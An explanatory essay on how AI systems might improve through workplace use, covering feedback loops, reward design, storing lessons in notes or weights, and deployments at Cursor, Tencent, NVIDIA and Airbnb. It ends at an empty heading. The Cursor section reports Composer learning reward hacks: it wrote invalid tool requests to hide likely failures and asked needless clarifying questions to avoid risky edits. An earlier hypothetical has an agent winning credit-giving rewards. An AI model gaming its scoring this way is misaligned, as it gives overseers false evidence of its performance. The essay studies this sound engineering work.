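# How AI could improve through use in the workplace, and other routes to faster AI progress

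## What does it mean for an AI system to improve through use?

An AI system improves through use when the work it does helps make that system, or its successor, more capable. For example, the company behind an AI coding assistant can record which suggestions programmers keep or delete, and train the next version on that record. If the better version attracts more programmers, the company has more data to train on next time. Use also brings in money that the company can spend on computing power, and an AI company can use its own system to help build the next one. People who study AI disagree about whether these effects together produce ordinary product improvement or something much faster.

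Manufacturers saw a version of this effect long before computers. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists now call this pattern learning by doing.

Unlike workers in an aircraft factory, who learn while they build, the language models that companies sell today mostly do not learn while they are being used, because of how developers make them.

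### How developers make a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. It contains a neural network, which is made of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights start out random. Training then adjusts them until the network produces useful output.

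Pretraining is the longest stage. Developers show the model billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from across the internet. The model predicts what comes next, and when it is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

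Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model tries things, and training adjusts it towards whatever earns a higher score (the reward signal). For a programming problem with automatic tests, for example, the model writes several solutions, the tests run on each, and training adjusts the weights to make the steps behind the passing solutions more likely. Mathematics and code suit this method because a computer can check the answer. For an essay or a sales email, developers have usually relied on people's judgements of which output is better.

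Deployment means putting the system to real use, by customers or inside an organisation, including the company that built it. People using a deployed system constantly do things that could serve as scores for its work. For example, keeping an edit suggests that the system did well, while reopening a complaint suggests that it did badly. One of the main hopes for improvement through use is to turn such signals into reward.

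### Why the weights normally stay fixed

Developers stop adjusting a model's weights before they release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Telling a chatbot that it did well does not change its weights. The company may collect many such reactions and train a new version on them, but that version goes through its own tests before release.

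Part of the reason is technical. A network stores what it has learned across its weights, so changing them to teach it something new also disturbs what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it gets worse the further an update moves the weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) shows the problem on a small scale. The researchers wrote twenty facts, far fewer than a new employee picks up in a month, into the weights of Qwen3 models one after another, and checked whether each model could still use the earlier facts after the later ones had been added. Some of the forgetting was only partial: a model could stop using a fact in its answers while still rating it as more probable than before.

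*In-Cell Learning* (2026), which proposes a way for a released model to keep learning, argues that the main problem with changing a model's weights after release is that its existing tests and approvals lapse. These include a benchmark report, a safety review, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. Live updating would also give anyone who talks to the model influence over the product, and Transformer points out that malicious users could easily make such a model racist.

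A company can still learn from use, but the learning comes in batches, often months apart, and people decide what goes into each batch. The alternative is continual learning, in which a system makes lasting improvements from experience after release without losing earlier abilities.

### Agents and their harnesses

A model on its own only produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines an agent as a model plus everything around it that lets it act. To fix a bug, a coding agent reads the relevant files, proposes a change and runs the tests. If they fail, it reads the error message and tries again. The model writes each decision as text, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result.

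That software is the harness, which gives the model its tools, instructions and memory. Definitions vary slightly. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) includes the software that tracks a task and resumes it later, while Hugging Face uses the word only for the loop that calls the model and handles its tool calls, and counts the instructions as "scaffolding". The wider meaning is more useful for thinking about improvement, because a company can change any of this software without changing the model's weights.

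Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the company's Claude models cannot see the earlier turns of a conversation unless the harness sends them again. An agent can partly make up for this by writing notes to a file and reading them later. In one example, two models played the video game Pokémon for 14,000 steps. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillars, and was still in the second town. Claude Opus 4.6 had 10 files, including a list of lessons from its own failures, and had won three of the game's badges. The newer model is also better in many other ways, so the gap does not isolate the value of good notes. A test of searching for information, BrowseComp-Plus, provides a cleaner comparison because the model stayed the same. Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 60.4% to 67.2% once it had a folder to write in.

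An agent can get better with experience while its weights stay the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative does not count this as learning. The difference matters in practice because an operator can delete a bad note the agent has saved, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove an unwanted behavior from the weights.

### When a feedback loop accelerates

A feedback loop is a process whose output increases its later input. Improvement through use is a feedback loop if a better system gets more work and doing more work makes the system better. Runaway growth, which the phrase "feedback loop" tends to suggest, is only one possible result.

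Suppose an accounting agent can handle 400 of the 1,000 kinds of task in its field. Its first round of use shows the developers how to add 40 more. The improved agent wins new customers, whose work leads to further improvements, and so on for three rounds.

| Type of loop | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 400 | 440 | 460 | 470 |
| Steady | 400 | 440 | 480 | 520 |
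| Accelerating | 400 | 440 | 500 | 590 |

In the fading loop, each gain leads to a further gain half as large (40, 20, 10), and the total never passes 480. In the steady loop, every round adds 40. In the accelerating loop, each gain is one and a half times the last (40, 60, 90), and the agent would run out of tasks to master in the sixth round. Evidence that a loop exists is therefore weak evidence of acceleration. A company whose product improves with customer data may be in the fading loop, where feedback can at most double the original gain.

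Rounds may also get longer, because it takes longer to find out whether harder work has succeeded. If the accelerating agent's rounds last three months, then six, then twelve, its gains still grow from one round to the next, but the gain per month falls from about 13 to 10 to 7.5.

The word "accelerate" is also ambiguous, which confuses arguments about AI. A system that improves by 10% every round adds more each time, so it belongs in the accelerating row, even though its growth rate stays constant. People who predict that AI progress will accelerate usually make the stronger claim that the growth rate itself will rise.

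### Data, money and faster development

Use can raise capability by three routes, and they need quite different things from the user.

Data is the most direct route. Work leaves a record of what the user wanted, what the system did and what happened next, and developers can train on that record or use it to rewrite the harness. This route depends on what the work was, whether anyone can tell if it went well, and whether the customer permits the use of its data. A hospital that forbids its supplier to train on patient records, for example, contributes nothing to it.

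The same hospital still contributes revenue, which AI companies can spend on chips to run models for customers and train better ones. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that this loop could more than sustain itself, since a company with twice the chips can serve about twice the customers with a better model, and so might more than double its revenue. According to its figures, which run to late 2025, the computing power of leading AI companies was growing three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold, which is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. Investors had also put roughly $94 billion into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by October 2025, so revenue from use did not have to pay for all of those chips. Competition for chips has since become a major factor. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis,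 told the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic.

AI systems also speed up the work of their own developers, which requires no outside customers. An engineer whose coding agent finishes an experiment in a day instead of a week gets to the next model sooner, even if nobody trains on a record of the agent's work. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) collected recent evidence of this in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks at twice the rate of a year earlier, and that most of the speed-up was probably due to its use of AI. Anthropic's own estimate was that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work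 in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of AI users went from about $1,000 of coding-agent use a day to more than $7,000 over one summer. METR's finding is the most informative of these, since the OpenAI figure measures usage rather than output.

80,000 Hours uses one test for whether faster AI development would sustain itself. If research effort on AI algorithms doubles while the number of chips stays the same, the algorithms must at least double in quality. Each improvement would then be enough to produce the next.

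### One AI learning every job

In a June 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel argued that employees are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to do small jobs for the podcast, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated the results five out of ten. The main problem was that the results did not improve. A model might adapt to Patel's corrections a few paragraphs into an essay, but it lost what it had picked up by the end of the session. Better instructions did not fix this. Patel compared relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing the next student a written account of what went wrong.

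If developers removed this limitation, copies of one model could work across the economy, one in an accounts department and another in video editing, each learning its job as a person would. Unlike human employees, the copies could merge what they know, so in effect a single AI would be learning every job at once. Patel thought that such an AI might quite rapidly become a superintelligence, better than people at practically all intellectual work, even without further algorithmic progress (better methods for building and training models). Patel called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

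The argument depends on two abilities, learning on the job and pooling the results. Companies can already pool lessons slowly by gathering records from many customers and training the next version on all of them. Doing this quickly and continuously raises a difficulty that Patel did not discuss. If lessons from accounting and video editing go into the same weights, each new lesson can damage earlier ones, which is the forgetting problem on a far larger scale.

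Patel did not expect any of this soon, because there was no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models. In the essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. Patel also guessed that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Patel has since come to expect superintelligence by 2030 through automated AI research, but still held in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that missing learning abilities make AI less productive in ordinary jobs. Patel said that GPT-6 can solve famous open problems in mathematics but cannot do a video editor's job.

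Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the original Dwarkesh Podcast essay in a comment beneath it, but thought it distinguished too sharply between human learning and reinforcement learning. People at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. On Greenblatt's account, AI systems do this worse because they are poorer judges of their own success, especially once training rewards them for fooling the judge, and because they learn less from each example. Both are differences of degree and were shrinking. If Greenblatt is right, on-the-job learning may keep getting better and cheaper without ever arriving on a particular day. Greenblatt also doubted that the explosion would have to be quick. If learning from few examples takes enormous computing power, an AI that could learn every job might still take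 a long time to do so.

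## How does work done by an AI system become an improvement in it?

Suppose a packaging wholesaler uses an AI agent to answer customers who dispute their invoices. A bakery complains that the wholesaler billed it for 120 boxes but delivered only 100. The agent finds the order and a delivery note for 100 boxes, then drafts a reply offering £60 of credit. A clerk sends the draft unchanged, and the bakery writes back with thanks. At the end of the month, a stock check shows that the other 20 boxes went out on a second van the next day, so the wholesaler has given away £60 it did not owe.

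The lesson is to look for a second delivery before offering credit, but the agent will make the same mistake again unless someone has built a way for it to learn from this one. That takes a cycle of seven steps: act, record, judge the result, decide which action caused it, change the system, test the change and release it.

### From one dispute to a new version

The record must include the bakery's message, the documents the agent opened, its draft and what the clerk did with the draft. The record also needs the same case number that the wholesaler's other software uses. Without that number, nobody can connect a stock check in the warehouse system to an email sent three weeks earlier.

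This case is harder to judge than it looks because the clerk approved the draft and the customer was happy. Only the later stock check showed that the reply was wrong.

Even then, "wrong" applies to the whole case. The agent may have taken a dozen steps and got most of them right, including finding the order, doing the arithmetic and writing politely. Its mistake was to stop after opening one delivery note. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of finding the responsible step. Reinforcement learning mostly solves it by comparing several attempts at the same task. That works in a simulation, but a real dispute happens only once, so the wholesaler can't send the bakery eight different replies to see which works best.

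Another approach is to have a model read the record and write down what it should have done. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, tried this at Microsoft Research with small models playing two puzzle games whose rules the models had to discover. In one game, a model solved 7.5% of puzzles without any experience. Giving it raw records of earlier games raised that to 10.9%, and giving it lessons it had extracted from such records raised it to 18.2%. The method needs only a description of what happened, not a numerical score, and most workplaces produce plenty of such descriptions.

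Next, the developers change the agent and test it. A sensible test reruns old disputes with known answers, including many where the goods really were missing, because an agent that has learned to suspect a second van might start refusing credit that customers are owed. If the new version passes, the company can release it to some customers first and compare results. The new version's work then supplies the records for the next round of changes.

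Some companies already run the whole cycle quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, does it in about five hours. Cursor collects billions of fragments of text from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into scores, adjusts all the model's weights, then tests the result and releases it.

### Signals at work

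The wholesaler can judge whether the agent did well from several signals, which differ in how soon they arrive and how they mislead.

| Signal | Feedback delay | Noise | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk sends, edits or discards the draft | Minutes | Moderate: clerks differ, and busy ones approve without reading | Favours replies that look right |
| Clerk writes a correction | Minutes to hours | Low | Covers only the mistakes that a clerk notices |
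| Customer reopens the dispute | Days to weeks | Moderate: some customers always argue and others never do | Favours generosity, since few customers complain about too much credit |
| Stock check or audit | Weeks | Low | Favours caution, if auditors look only for money given away |
| Customer stays or leaves | Months to a year | High: prices and rivals matter more than one reply | Misses small harms |

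Noise and bias need different remedies, because noise averages out over enough cases and bias doesn't. If customers thank an agent for giving money away, training it on ten thousand such responses would only reinforce the behavior. The best signals in the table are also the scarcest, because written corrections and audits take up people's time.

The developers then have to turn the signals into a number. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives an example from a Cursor feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. Suppose the feature should show a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The developers can set a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*). This simplifies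 to *p* − 0.25, which is positive only when *p* is above 25%.

The invoice agent could learn in the same way when to settle a dispute and when to pass it to a clerk. Mistakes are more serious here, so the reward might be 0.1 for a correct settlement, −0.9 for a wrong one and 0 for passing it on. If the agent has a probability *p* of being right, its average reward for settling is *p* − 0.9, so it does better by settling only when *p* is above 90%. What the agent learns depends on how the developers define "correct". If they count a settlement as correct whenever the customer says thank you, the agent can earn a high score by giving every customer a credit, which is a simple case of reward hacking.

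### Feedback delay

Feedback delay is the time between an action and usable evidence of whether it worked. The delay is short in coding, where automatic tests often finish in minutes and Cursor's users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit.

Now suppose the wholesaler asks an agent for a sales strategy, and the agent recommends selling to hotel chains, which may take six months to sign a contract. The wholesaler might complete 40 such negotiations in a year, and each could succeed or fail because a rival cut its prices or a buyer changed jobs. If each round of improvement depends on the results of the last, five-hour cycles allow up to 1,750 rounds a year, while six-month cycles allow two. The wholesaler could use earlier signs instead, such as whether the buyer agreed to a second meeting, but a strategy that leads to more meetings may not lead to more contracts.

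The delay may grow even for code, because agents are taking on longer tasks and checking in with users less often. Jackson and colleagues expect this to make feedback rarer but clearer, since the user will be judging a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. That seems right where one person can tell from looking at the result whether it is good. Judging the finished work helps much less with the hotel strategy, because its result depends on many things besides the agent's advice.

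*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in training a model on noisy results. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, to predict whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the following 30 days. Reinforcement learning made the model worse on both earlier and later years, because bad predictions often earned a reward by luck. Self-distillation worked better. It trains each new version of the model towards the previous version's answers, so no single year can change the model much. With this method, the model's accuracy on later years rose from roughly 50% to about 62%. Share prices are an extreme case, but the result suggests that developers can use slow, noisy feedback if they have the model learn from it slowly.

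### Where to store a lesson

The quickest way to store the lesson about the second van is to write it in a note. Many agents already rely on such notes. Drew's *How OpenClaw Learns New Things* describes "skills", text instructions that an agent reads before a particular kind of task. Users of OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents, can download skills written by other people. A note takes effect at once, and anyone can read, correct or delete it.

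When there are many notes, the harness usually searches them and gives the model those that most resemble the current request. These can mislead the model, because similar requests may need different responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, gave an agent two batches of requests that looked alike and used the same tools but needed opposite responses. In the first batch the agent had to ask the user for missing details. In the second it had everything it needed and lost marks for asking. Storing notes and retrieving the most similar one raised its accuracy on the first batch by 12.5 percentage points, but 8 of those points disappeared once it had also taken notes on the second.

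Putting every lesson into one set of instructions avoids the search, but each instruction then applies to every task and can conflict with what some of them need. In the same test, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions gained 15.5 points on the first batch and lost 13 of those points during the second. The instructions can also grow long. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), an automatic optimiser expanded an agent's instructions from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, adding many exact file paths and error messages from particular test tasks. The wholesaler's equivalent would be a long list of rules about individual bakeries.

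The developers can also change the harness's code. For the invoice agent, they could make the software fetch every delivery linked to an order before the model sees the dispute. This is probably the best fix for the second van, since the model might overlook a note but can't skip a step that ordinary software carries out. However, code suits lessons that are always true, and changes written automatically need broad tests. Chen and colleagues tried a method that edits instructions, memory and code, and keeps an edit only if it improves results on the current kind of task. On a sequence of three databases, it still finished 1.5 points below where it started. Across all their task sequences, the three methods ended between 1.4 and 3.7 points ahead on average, a small improvement.

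Training can instead put the lesson into a small set of extra weights, usually through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and leave the original model unchanged. Transformer compares these extra weights to a sticky note added to a cookbook, and points out that each add-on takes up only as much memory as a short phone video. A company can give each customer a separate add-on and remove it if it goes wrong. Because an add-on is so small, it can adjust what the model already does but can't make it an expert in an unrelated field.

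Changing all of a model's weights allows the largest improvements but carries the greatest risk of forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods on the same small model, and none was best at everything. When the model learned three unrelated subjects in turn, rewriting its instructions raised its score on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when it moved on to biology. Self-distillation into the full weights was the only method to finish at or above its starting score in all three subjects. But when the model had to learn facts that had recently changed on Wikipedia, self-distillation halved its score on facts that had not changed. It was also bad at replacing outdated facts, for the same reason that it preserved old skills. Larger models may behave differently, but the results suggest that a company should choose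 where to store a lesson based on the kind of lesson.

### Why records go stale

When developers do train the weights, they prefer records made by the current version of the model. Researchers call these records on-policy data, because they use "policy" to mean the way a model chooses its actions.

Suppose last month's invoice agent offered credit too readily, and this month's version checks deliveries but writes such stiff emails that customers complain. Last month's records contain plenty of evidence about credit but almost none about stiff emails, because the old version didn't write any. Training the new version on those records would keep pushing it to be careful with credit, possibly until it refused credit to customers who deserved it.

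There is also a mathematical reason. The standard method works out how to change the model's weights to make each action it took more likely, then multiplies that change by the reward the action earned. The average of these changes over many actions points towards higher reward only if the model being trained chose those actions. Jackson and colleagues explain that after a single update, the old data comes from a different model. Cursor therefore has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next step, which took 1.5 to 2 hours for its edit-suggestion model. Developers can partly correct for older data, but the correction gets less reliable as the versions become more different. This is especially awkward for the hotel strategy, because by the time a contract is signed or lost, the company may have replaced the model several times since it gave the advice.

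A model can learn more from its own experience than from a stronger model's. Dong and colleagues trained a small model on lessons from its own games and, separately, on lessons from a model more than twice its size. The share of puzzles the small model solved rose from 7.3% to 31.1% with its own lessons, but only to 22.7% with the larger model's, perhaps because some of the larger model's lessons described strategies the small model could not carry out. Training on the small model's own answers also did less damage to its ability to follow unrelated instructions.

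### Separate copies or pooled lessons

The agent's supplier has to decide who should benefit from the lesson. It could update only the wholesaler's copy, or it could combine lessons from all its customers into one model.

Pooling data from many companies makes it much faster to tell whether an update helps. Suppose customers reopen 20% of disputes and an update would lower that to 18%. Detecting the difference reliably takes roughly 12,000 disputes, half under each version. A wholesaler with 300 disputes a month would need more than three years to collect them. A supplier serving a thousand similar wholesalers would have enough in less than two days, although it would still have to wait weeks to see which disputes were reopened.

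The drawback of pooling is that customers want different things. Another wholesaler may never use a second van, and a third may credit anything under £100 without checking because checking costs more. A pooled model has to learn which lesson applies to whom, and Chen and colleagues found that agents struggled with conflicting procedures even in a test with only two. Pooling could also reveal one customer's prices or terms to another. Combining copies that have each learned separately may be even harder. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), Dwarkesh Patel acknowledged that this could be harder than updating a single customer's weights and predicted that it would be solved in time, but didn't suggest how. For now, a natural compromise is to pool general skills in the shared weights and keep each customer's rules in notes or an add-on.

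Separate copies have a further problem, which is the cost of running them. To produce text, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory and then calculate with them. Fetching is slow: a modern chip can do about 300 calculations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. AI companies therefore fetch the weights once and use them for many requests at the same time. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a set of study cards for an interview on the subject, works out how many requests are needed to keep the chip busy:

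requests at once = 300 × (all weights ÷ weights used for each fragment of text)

The calculation assumes the model DeepSeek V3 uses an eighth of its weights for each fragment, which gives 300 × 8 = 2,400 requests. It leaves out the memory each conversation takes up, so it is only a rough guide.

A customer with a full set of personal weights can't share the work of fetching them with anyone else. Patel estimated that a single user might need more than 100 times as much computing power for the same text. A very large company would avoid this because its staff and agents make thousands of requests at once, but the wholesaler, with perhaps 20 disputes in progress, would still need much more computing power. Add-ons mostly avoid the problem, because customers can still share the main weights. If small add-ons can hold what an agent learns about a company, personalised AI could be cheap for everyone.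 If it takes full weights, big organisations will have a considerable advantage.

### Are notes enough?

Patel doubts that notes or small workarounds can replace proper learning. Returning to the saxophone comparison in the August 2026 essay, Patel says even an endless line of students passing on notes would not help, because no text could let a beginner play well at the first attempt. At some point the experience has to go into the brain. Patel thinks many workplace skills are like this.

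Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued the opposite in a 2025 reply to Patel's first essay. Lambert called continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". On this view, models seem unable to learn a job mainly because nobody gives them the information a colleague would have. Hardly anyone has put all the relevant material from their work into a form a model can read, though there may not be much of it. By one estimate, every article Lambert had published on Interconnects came to about 500,000 tokens (fragments of text), which some models could already take in at once. Lambert expected longer inputs, better retrieval and stronger reasoning to produce something indistinguishable from continual learning, and expected models to feel as if they adapt rapidly by around 2027. Lambert conceded that without better memory features, the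 models of the time were "hopeless" at it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems closer to Lambert's view. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he told Patel that human-style learning was an interesting puzzle but probably didn't matter.

The saxophone is a slightly unfair example, since playing it depends on physical skill and most office work is already done through text. One sentence is enough to teach the invoice agent about second vans. But an experienced clerk may also have a sense of which customers are bluffing, and might not be able to put that into writing, even at length. The disagreement is largely about how much of a job depends on knowledge that is this hard to write down.

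Tests so far give Lambert some support. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems sequences of related tasks, such as answering 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. It measured how much each system gained from remembering earlier tasks, as a share of the most it could have gained. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result, 25.4%, when its whole history was kept in context, and 18.2% when it kept notes instead. With GPT-5.4, one automatic memory system matched the full history, while another gained less than half as much and cost over three times more to run. More context generally worked better than cleverer note-taking, as Lambert would expect. But even the best system missed about three quarters of the possible gain, and systems often persisted with early mistakes after feedback had shown that they were wrong. These models date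 from the first months of 2026, and newer ones may do better. *When Memories Get Good* reports that models are getting better at ignoring irrelevant notes, and predicts that this simple form of continual learning will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027.

In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, a reader of Patel's original essay suggested that an agent's whole career could be a single long session, with everything kept in view, but also listed the obstacles. The reader estimated that a software engineer's career contains about a million times more text than a model could take in at once. Longer inputs also cost more to process, and after the first few examples, each additional one helps less.

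The two approaches can also work together. When Dong and colleagues tested a model on puzzle games, adding notes helped at first but stopped helping as the notes filled the available space. The researchers then trained the model to behave as if it had the notes, which moved the lessons into its weights. Its success rate rose from 18.2% with the notes to 21.4% without them. In the experiments that repeated the process, the improved model began the next round of collecting lessons at a higher level of performance. An invoice agent could likewise keep this month's lessons in notes that the wholesaler can check, and later training could move the ones that prove useful into its weights.

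## What have systems that learn from live use achieved so far?

Companies that train AI systems on live use have measured improvements, most of them modest. The best evidence comes from coding tools, which have many users and quick feedback. Two companies have also published results from assistants they built for their own staff. Several researchers have tested small models that learn from simulated feedback.

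### Cursor's live training

In March 2026 Cursor described how it trains its coding model, Composer, on its users' reactions. Composer had learned mostly in simulated coding sessions, and Jackson and colleagues explain that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can also sometimes tell that a simulated session is fake.

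Each five-hour cycle needs billions of tokens because a single user's reaction is weak evidence about how to change the weights. A new version must pass several tests before release, including CursorBench, a set of coding tasks taken from the work of Cursor's engineers.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses took 10.3% less time. Cursor does not give the original rates or the number of users. If these are relative changes and 80% of edits had lasted before, about 82% lasted afterwards. That gain would be useful to a large company, but few individual users would notice it. Cursor also reports only one overall change for each measure, so we can't tell whether later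 cycles helped as much as earlier ones.

Composer also learned two ways to get better scores without doing better work. One involved the requests it writes to read a file or run a command, which must follow an exact format. Cursor originally threw away any example with an invalid request, so Composer learned to write invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

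The other reward hack was harder to recognise. Part of the score depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not lose points for code it didn't write, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question instead. Sometimes a question is the right response, but the scoring did not penalise asking too many, and Composer's editing rate began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed because it was monitoring that rate, and changed the scoring to stabilise it.

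Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want working code and react badly if they don't get it. I expect this to hold for the crudest tricks, but a user who gets a sensible-looking question has little reason to complain. The clarifying questions also make the A/B result harder to interpret, because a model that asks a question instead of making a risky edit will have a larger share of its edits kept. The published test results do not include the editing rate.

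### How much came from simulated training

Most of Composer's ability came from training other than live use. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started with Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on a large dataset, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% on CursorBench, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2%, and Composer 2 scored 61.3%, close to the 63.9% of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Cursor attributes the improvement over Kimi to the extra training on code and the simulated sessions.

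The gain of 17 percentage points on CursorBench from one version to the next is much larger than what live training appears to have added, although the results are not directly comparable because CursorBench measures success on difficult tasks and the A/B test measured reactions to everyday ones. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor attributes the next model's improvement to more training, harder simulated tasks and new training methods. It reports using 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2 and does not mention live training.

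Use did help indirectly. Cursor chose its simulated problems to match what people most often ask Composer to do. It also built a test of coding knowledge from cases where earlier versions of Composer had to look something up, and used it to choose which model to start from. A company may therefore gain more by using what it learns from its users to decide what to simulate than by training on their reactions.

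### Learning from corrected code

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, reported a larger gain from live use. Its coding tool suggests code at the programmer's cursor, and more than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud use it each day. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the tool on what these programmers eventually wrote. Once the programmer has moved on, the system takes the code that is now where the cursor was. Another language model trims it to the part that would have been useful as a suggestion, and the tool is trained to produce that part. This is more informative than a rejection because it gives the tool a correct answer to learn from.

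Over five months, the share of suggestions from Tencent's coding tool that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all code that came from the tool rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. The second figure matters because a tool can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer, safer suggestions, and Tencent trained this one partly on when to make none. The tool probably became much better at choosing when to make a suggestion and somewhat better at writing code.

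The improvement carried over to users outside Tencent, whose acceptance rate was 37.6% with the new model and 25.0% with a version trained only on ordinary data. The rate rose for every group of programming languages tested, so the tool had learned more than the habits of Tencent's own programmers. It is less clear whether the model lost any older abilities, because the team chose to measure everyday use instead of standard coding tests.

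The tool's gains over those five months came from engineers finding better ways to extract, trim, check and mix training examples, not from the tool improving by itself. Its main training used a fixed set of 50,000 examples. In a separate test on Python code, the team increased the number of examples from 30,000 to 200,000 and saw no clear levelling off in performance. However, that test measured how closely the output matched a reference answer, not whether programmers found it useful.

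### Two workplace assistants

Feedback is much scarcer in most offices. The AI chip designer NVIDIA has an internal assistant that answers questions about topics such as company policies, benefits and the cafeteria menu. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) reports that the assistant serves more than 30,000 employees but has only about 800 users and 2,000 questions a week. In the first three months, employees gave 495 answers a thumbs-down, or roughly one for every 50 questions, and most people did not explain what was wrong.

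The developers had to work out the causes of the bad answers largely by hand. They found that 26 of the bad answers (5.25%) came from sending the question to the wrong part of the system. For example, the assistant looked in a calendar of public holidays for the number of vacation days in Canada. They estimated that another 3.2% came from rewriting the question badly before searching. They fixed these two errors, which together accounted for only about one bad answer in twelve.

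The main benefit was speed. To decide where to send each question, NVIDIA replaced a model with 70 billion weights with a specially trained one with 8 billion, which had an accuracy of 96% and cut the delay by 70%. Retraining the model that rewrites questions made it 40% faster and raised its accuracy by 3.7%, although the developers measured this on artificial questions based on the failures they had studied. Forgetting matters less here than in a general assistant, because each of these models does one narrow task.

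Airbnb got more feedback by making it part of the job. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with 40 customer-support workers, whose software found relevant documents and suggested replies. For each case, the workers compared two replies and recorded whether they used one and why. They also marked which documents were relevant and named any that were missing. Each worker did this for about 11 cases a day, for a total of more than 5,000 cases across the group, and remained about as productive as colleagues who did not.

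Airbnb previously collected such judgements separately from live work, and updating the models took three months. The pilot cut that to weeks. The table compares the original models with models trained on the earlier judgements and on those from the pilot.

| Measure | Original | Earlier judgements | Pilot judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found among the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
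| Relevant documents among the top 8 | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness of replies (0 to 1) | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness of replies (0 to 1) | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

On each measure, training on the earlier judgements alone produced between about half and 70% of the total improvement. The comparison also somewhat favours the pilot, since the test cases came from it. But people preferred the new replies, choosing them in 60% of comparisons and the original model's in 33%, and support workers' use of the suggestions rose by 4.5%.

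These gains applied to later cases of the same kind, and Airbnb did not test other kinds of work. It found signs of forgetting. Models trained on both old and new cases did better than models trained only on new ones, by 8% on old cases and 4% on recent ones. Training on people's preferences alone made replies more helpful but their citations less accurate. The developers corrected this by keeping only examples where the worker had used the reply.

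### Experiments with simulated feedback

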